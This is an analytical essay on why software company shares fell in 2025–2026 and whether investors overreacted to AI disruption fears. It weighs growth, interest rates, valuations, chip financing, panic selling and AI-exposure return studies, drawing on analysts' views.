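Software companies' growth had been slowing for years before the rout. Among American companies with revenue above $100 million, median revenue growth fell from about 27% in mid-2021 to 12% in late 2025, according to Verus Financial's *From Chatbots to Coworkers* (2026). This slowdown seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the rout, because investors were still paying 32.6 times earnings in October 2025, when most of it had already happened. If it were the main cause, multiples should have fallen gradually with growth, and shares in the companies slowing most should have fallen furthest. Slower growth better explains falls on particular days, such as Microsoft's in January and ServiceNow's in October.

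Interest rates are a poor explanation for the fall in software share prices over the winter as a whole. Higher rates would reduce the value of every company whose profits lie far in the future, including those that AI doesn't threaten. But S&P Global reports that a North American software index lost more than 20% from the start of 2026 to 6 February, while the S&P 500 was flat. Software multiples used to fall when the yield on five-year US government bonds rose. PitchBook (2026) found that this relationship no longer held, because rates had fallen slightly while multiples had dropped to more than one standard deviation below their eight-year average. Rates may have mattered on 12 February, when strong employment figures reduced hopes of a rate cut and the S&P 500 fell 1.6%.

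Chessum thinks high starting multiples amplified the fear of AI. This fits the valuation formula, in which the same disruption rate takes a larger percentage off a higher multiple, so the most expensive shares would fall furthest. But software had been expensive for years, so its valuation can't explain why investors sold in February. By the middle of that month, its premium over the S&P 500 was the smallest since 2013, and the index still had further to fall.

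Early in 2026, investors moved money from software companies into chip makers. In May, software shares rose as chip makers' shares fell, according to Reuters' *US software stocks attempt a rebound as investors reassess AI risks* (2026). Doubts about how AI companies will pay for their data centres should hurt chip makers before software companies, which fits the move in May but not the earlier one.

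November fits the financing explanation much better. MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) mentions worries about the cost of the building boom, the resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive, and the prospect of more political scrutiny after the Democrats' election victories. Most of the losses were in chip shares. Herbert reports that Max Uleer of Deutsche Bank said investors now saw chip makers the way they had seen software companies six to nine months earlier.

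The remaining explanation is that investors sold indiscriminately. Emmanuel Cau, a strategist at Barclays, described their attitude in February as "sell first think later". If they sold anything that looked like software, companies with little to fear from AI should have fallen with the rest and recovered most afterwards. Some did, including cybersecurity companies, whose shares dropped on 20 February, when Anthropic released a tool that finds flaws in code, and then became some of the year's biggest winners. AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, lost 19.7% on 12 February despite beating profit forecasts (Fortune).

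The fall on 17 November also looks indiscriminate, since 25 of 28 larger systems-software shares went down. AktienCheck reports two explanations, that a series of technology outages had unnerved investors and that fund managers were selling software shares to make room for Anthropic's stock market listing. Neither is much evidence about Salesforce's competitors.

Panic can't fully explain the falls, because Intuit and ServiceNow were still down by more than 40% in late November, nine months after the rout. Some investors were also betting against software well before the rout. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, and Chessum found that the proportion of North American software companies' market value out on loan rose from 0.6–0.65% in summer 2025 to 1.2% on 20 January.

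### How shares respond to AI use and new models

A more systematic approach is to compare many companies over many AI releases. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, use records from the AI marketplace OpenRouter, which handles about 2% of the world's AI use. For each week from January 2024 to April 2026, they combine the growth in tokens, spending and active users into one number, AI. They then estimate each company's exposure, β, from its returns over the previous 13 weeks:

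$$r = \alpha + \beta \times AI + b \times r_m + \varepsilon$$

Here r is the return on the company's shares, r_m is the return on the whole market, and ε is the part of the company's return that the other terms don't explain. A positive β means the shares tend to beat the market in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast.

Borri and colleagues rank about 3,400 American companies by β every week and compare the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth. The most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% over the five trading days after 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Adjusting for differences in characteristics such as size, profitability and recent share performance reduces the gap to 0.9%. That is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance would produce a gap that large up to one time in ten if releases made no difference.

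The gap suggests that investors reconsider which companies will do well when a new model comes out. It could also be some evidence of displacement. In the weekly results, after adjustment for everything except recent performance, the low-exposure companies trailed by 0.32% a week and the high-exposure companies gained 0.22%, so the low-exposure companies accounted for more of the gap.

However, the laggards are not obviously companies that AI competes with. The vaccine maker Moderna, the cosmetics company Estée Lauder and the chip designer AMD have some of the most negative exposures, while the average for high-technology companies is close to zero. AppLovin has the highest exposure in the S&P 500, yet investors had sold it heavily on 12 February because they thought AI would probably hurt it. A β estimated from 13 weekly returns is also very imprecise. It measures how a share has moved with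 AI use, so a company can have a low β without being vulnerable to AI.

If investors paid extra for AI shares as insurance, as in Chen's model, they would accept lower returns on the shares that gain most from AI. Borri and colleagues found that high-exposure shares instead earned 0.6% a week more than low-exposure ones, or about 37% a year. That is far more than investors normally earn for taking risk, so AI probably advanced faster than they had expected. The gap is still 0.34% a week when the weeks of frontier releases are excluded, so investors would have to have learned of the faster progress in other weeks too. The data end in March 2026, before software shares recovered.

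Few event studies examine the rout directly. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studies 31 companies around 27 January, 24 February and 5 March. The clearest pattern was around 24 February, when shares in older service vendors traded at about twice their normal volume. Shares in the seven software and infrastructure companies chosen for comparison did too, so the heavy trading wasn't specific to the companies supposedly under threat.

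### Whether the selling was an overreaction

Many analysts said at the time that investors had overreacted. Mark Murphy of J.P. Morgan called it an "illogical leap" to conclude from a few office plug-ins that every company would write its own replacements for critical software (The Star's *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption*, 2026). Dan Ives of Wedbush thought investors were pricing in an unrealistic doomsday scenario, because many customers wouldn't risk their data in a migration. The fund manager Mark Casey told investors that the fall in Salesforce's share price in particular was unjustified, because customers had built their work around its products (Morningstar's *What Top Investors Think of the US Software Apocalypse*).

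The market strategist Jordi Visser called the fall in software shares a "regime shift" and predicted lower multiples for "anything related to software" (Finviz's *AI Disruption Is Reshaping Software*). Mark Schmehl, who runs two large Canadian funds for Fidelity, argued in March that software had earned high margins because programmers were scarce, and that AI had ended that scarcity. He thought the sector as a whole wasn't worth owning for the time being. But he thought investors had sold too indiscriminately, and he liked Shopify because it is a shopping and payments business that happens to use software.

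By October, Murphy and Ives had been closer to right about the sector as a whole. Visser's prediction was too broad, since cybersecurity companies' multiples have risen. Schmehl warned about the sector within weeks of its low, though his distinction between companies has proved largely correct. Salesforce, Casey's example, has done worse than the index. It recovered strongly in August but was down more than 30% for the year again by late November.

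A rebound doesn't prove that the February prices were wrong. Suppose a share is worth 100 if the company keeps its customers and 40 if AI takes them. If investors think the two equally likely, a fair price is 70. If another six months of good results raise the chance of keeping the customers to 80%, the fair price rises 26% to 88, even though 70 was reasonable given what investors knew before.

The good results of 2026 may also have come too early to show how much AI threatens established software companies. Sunil reports that Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to these companies.
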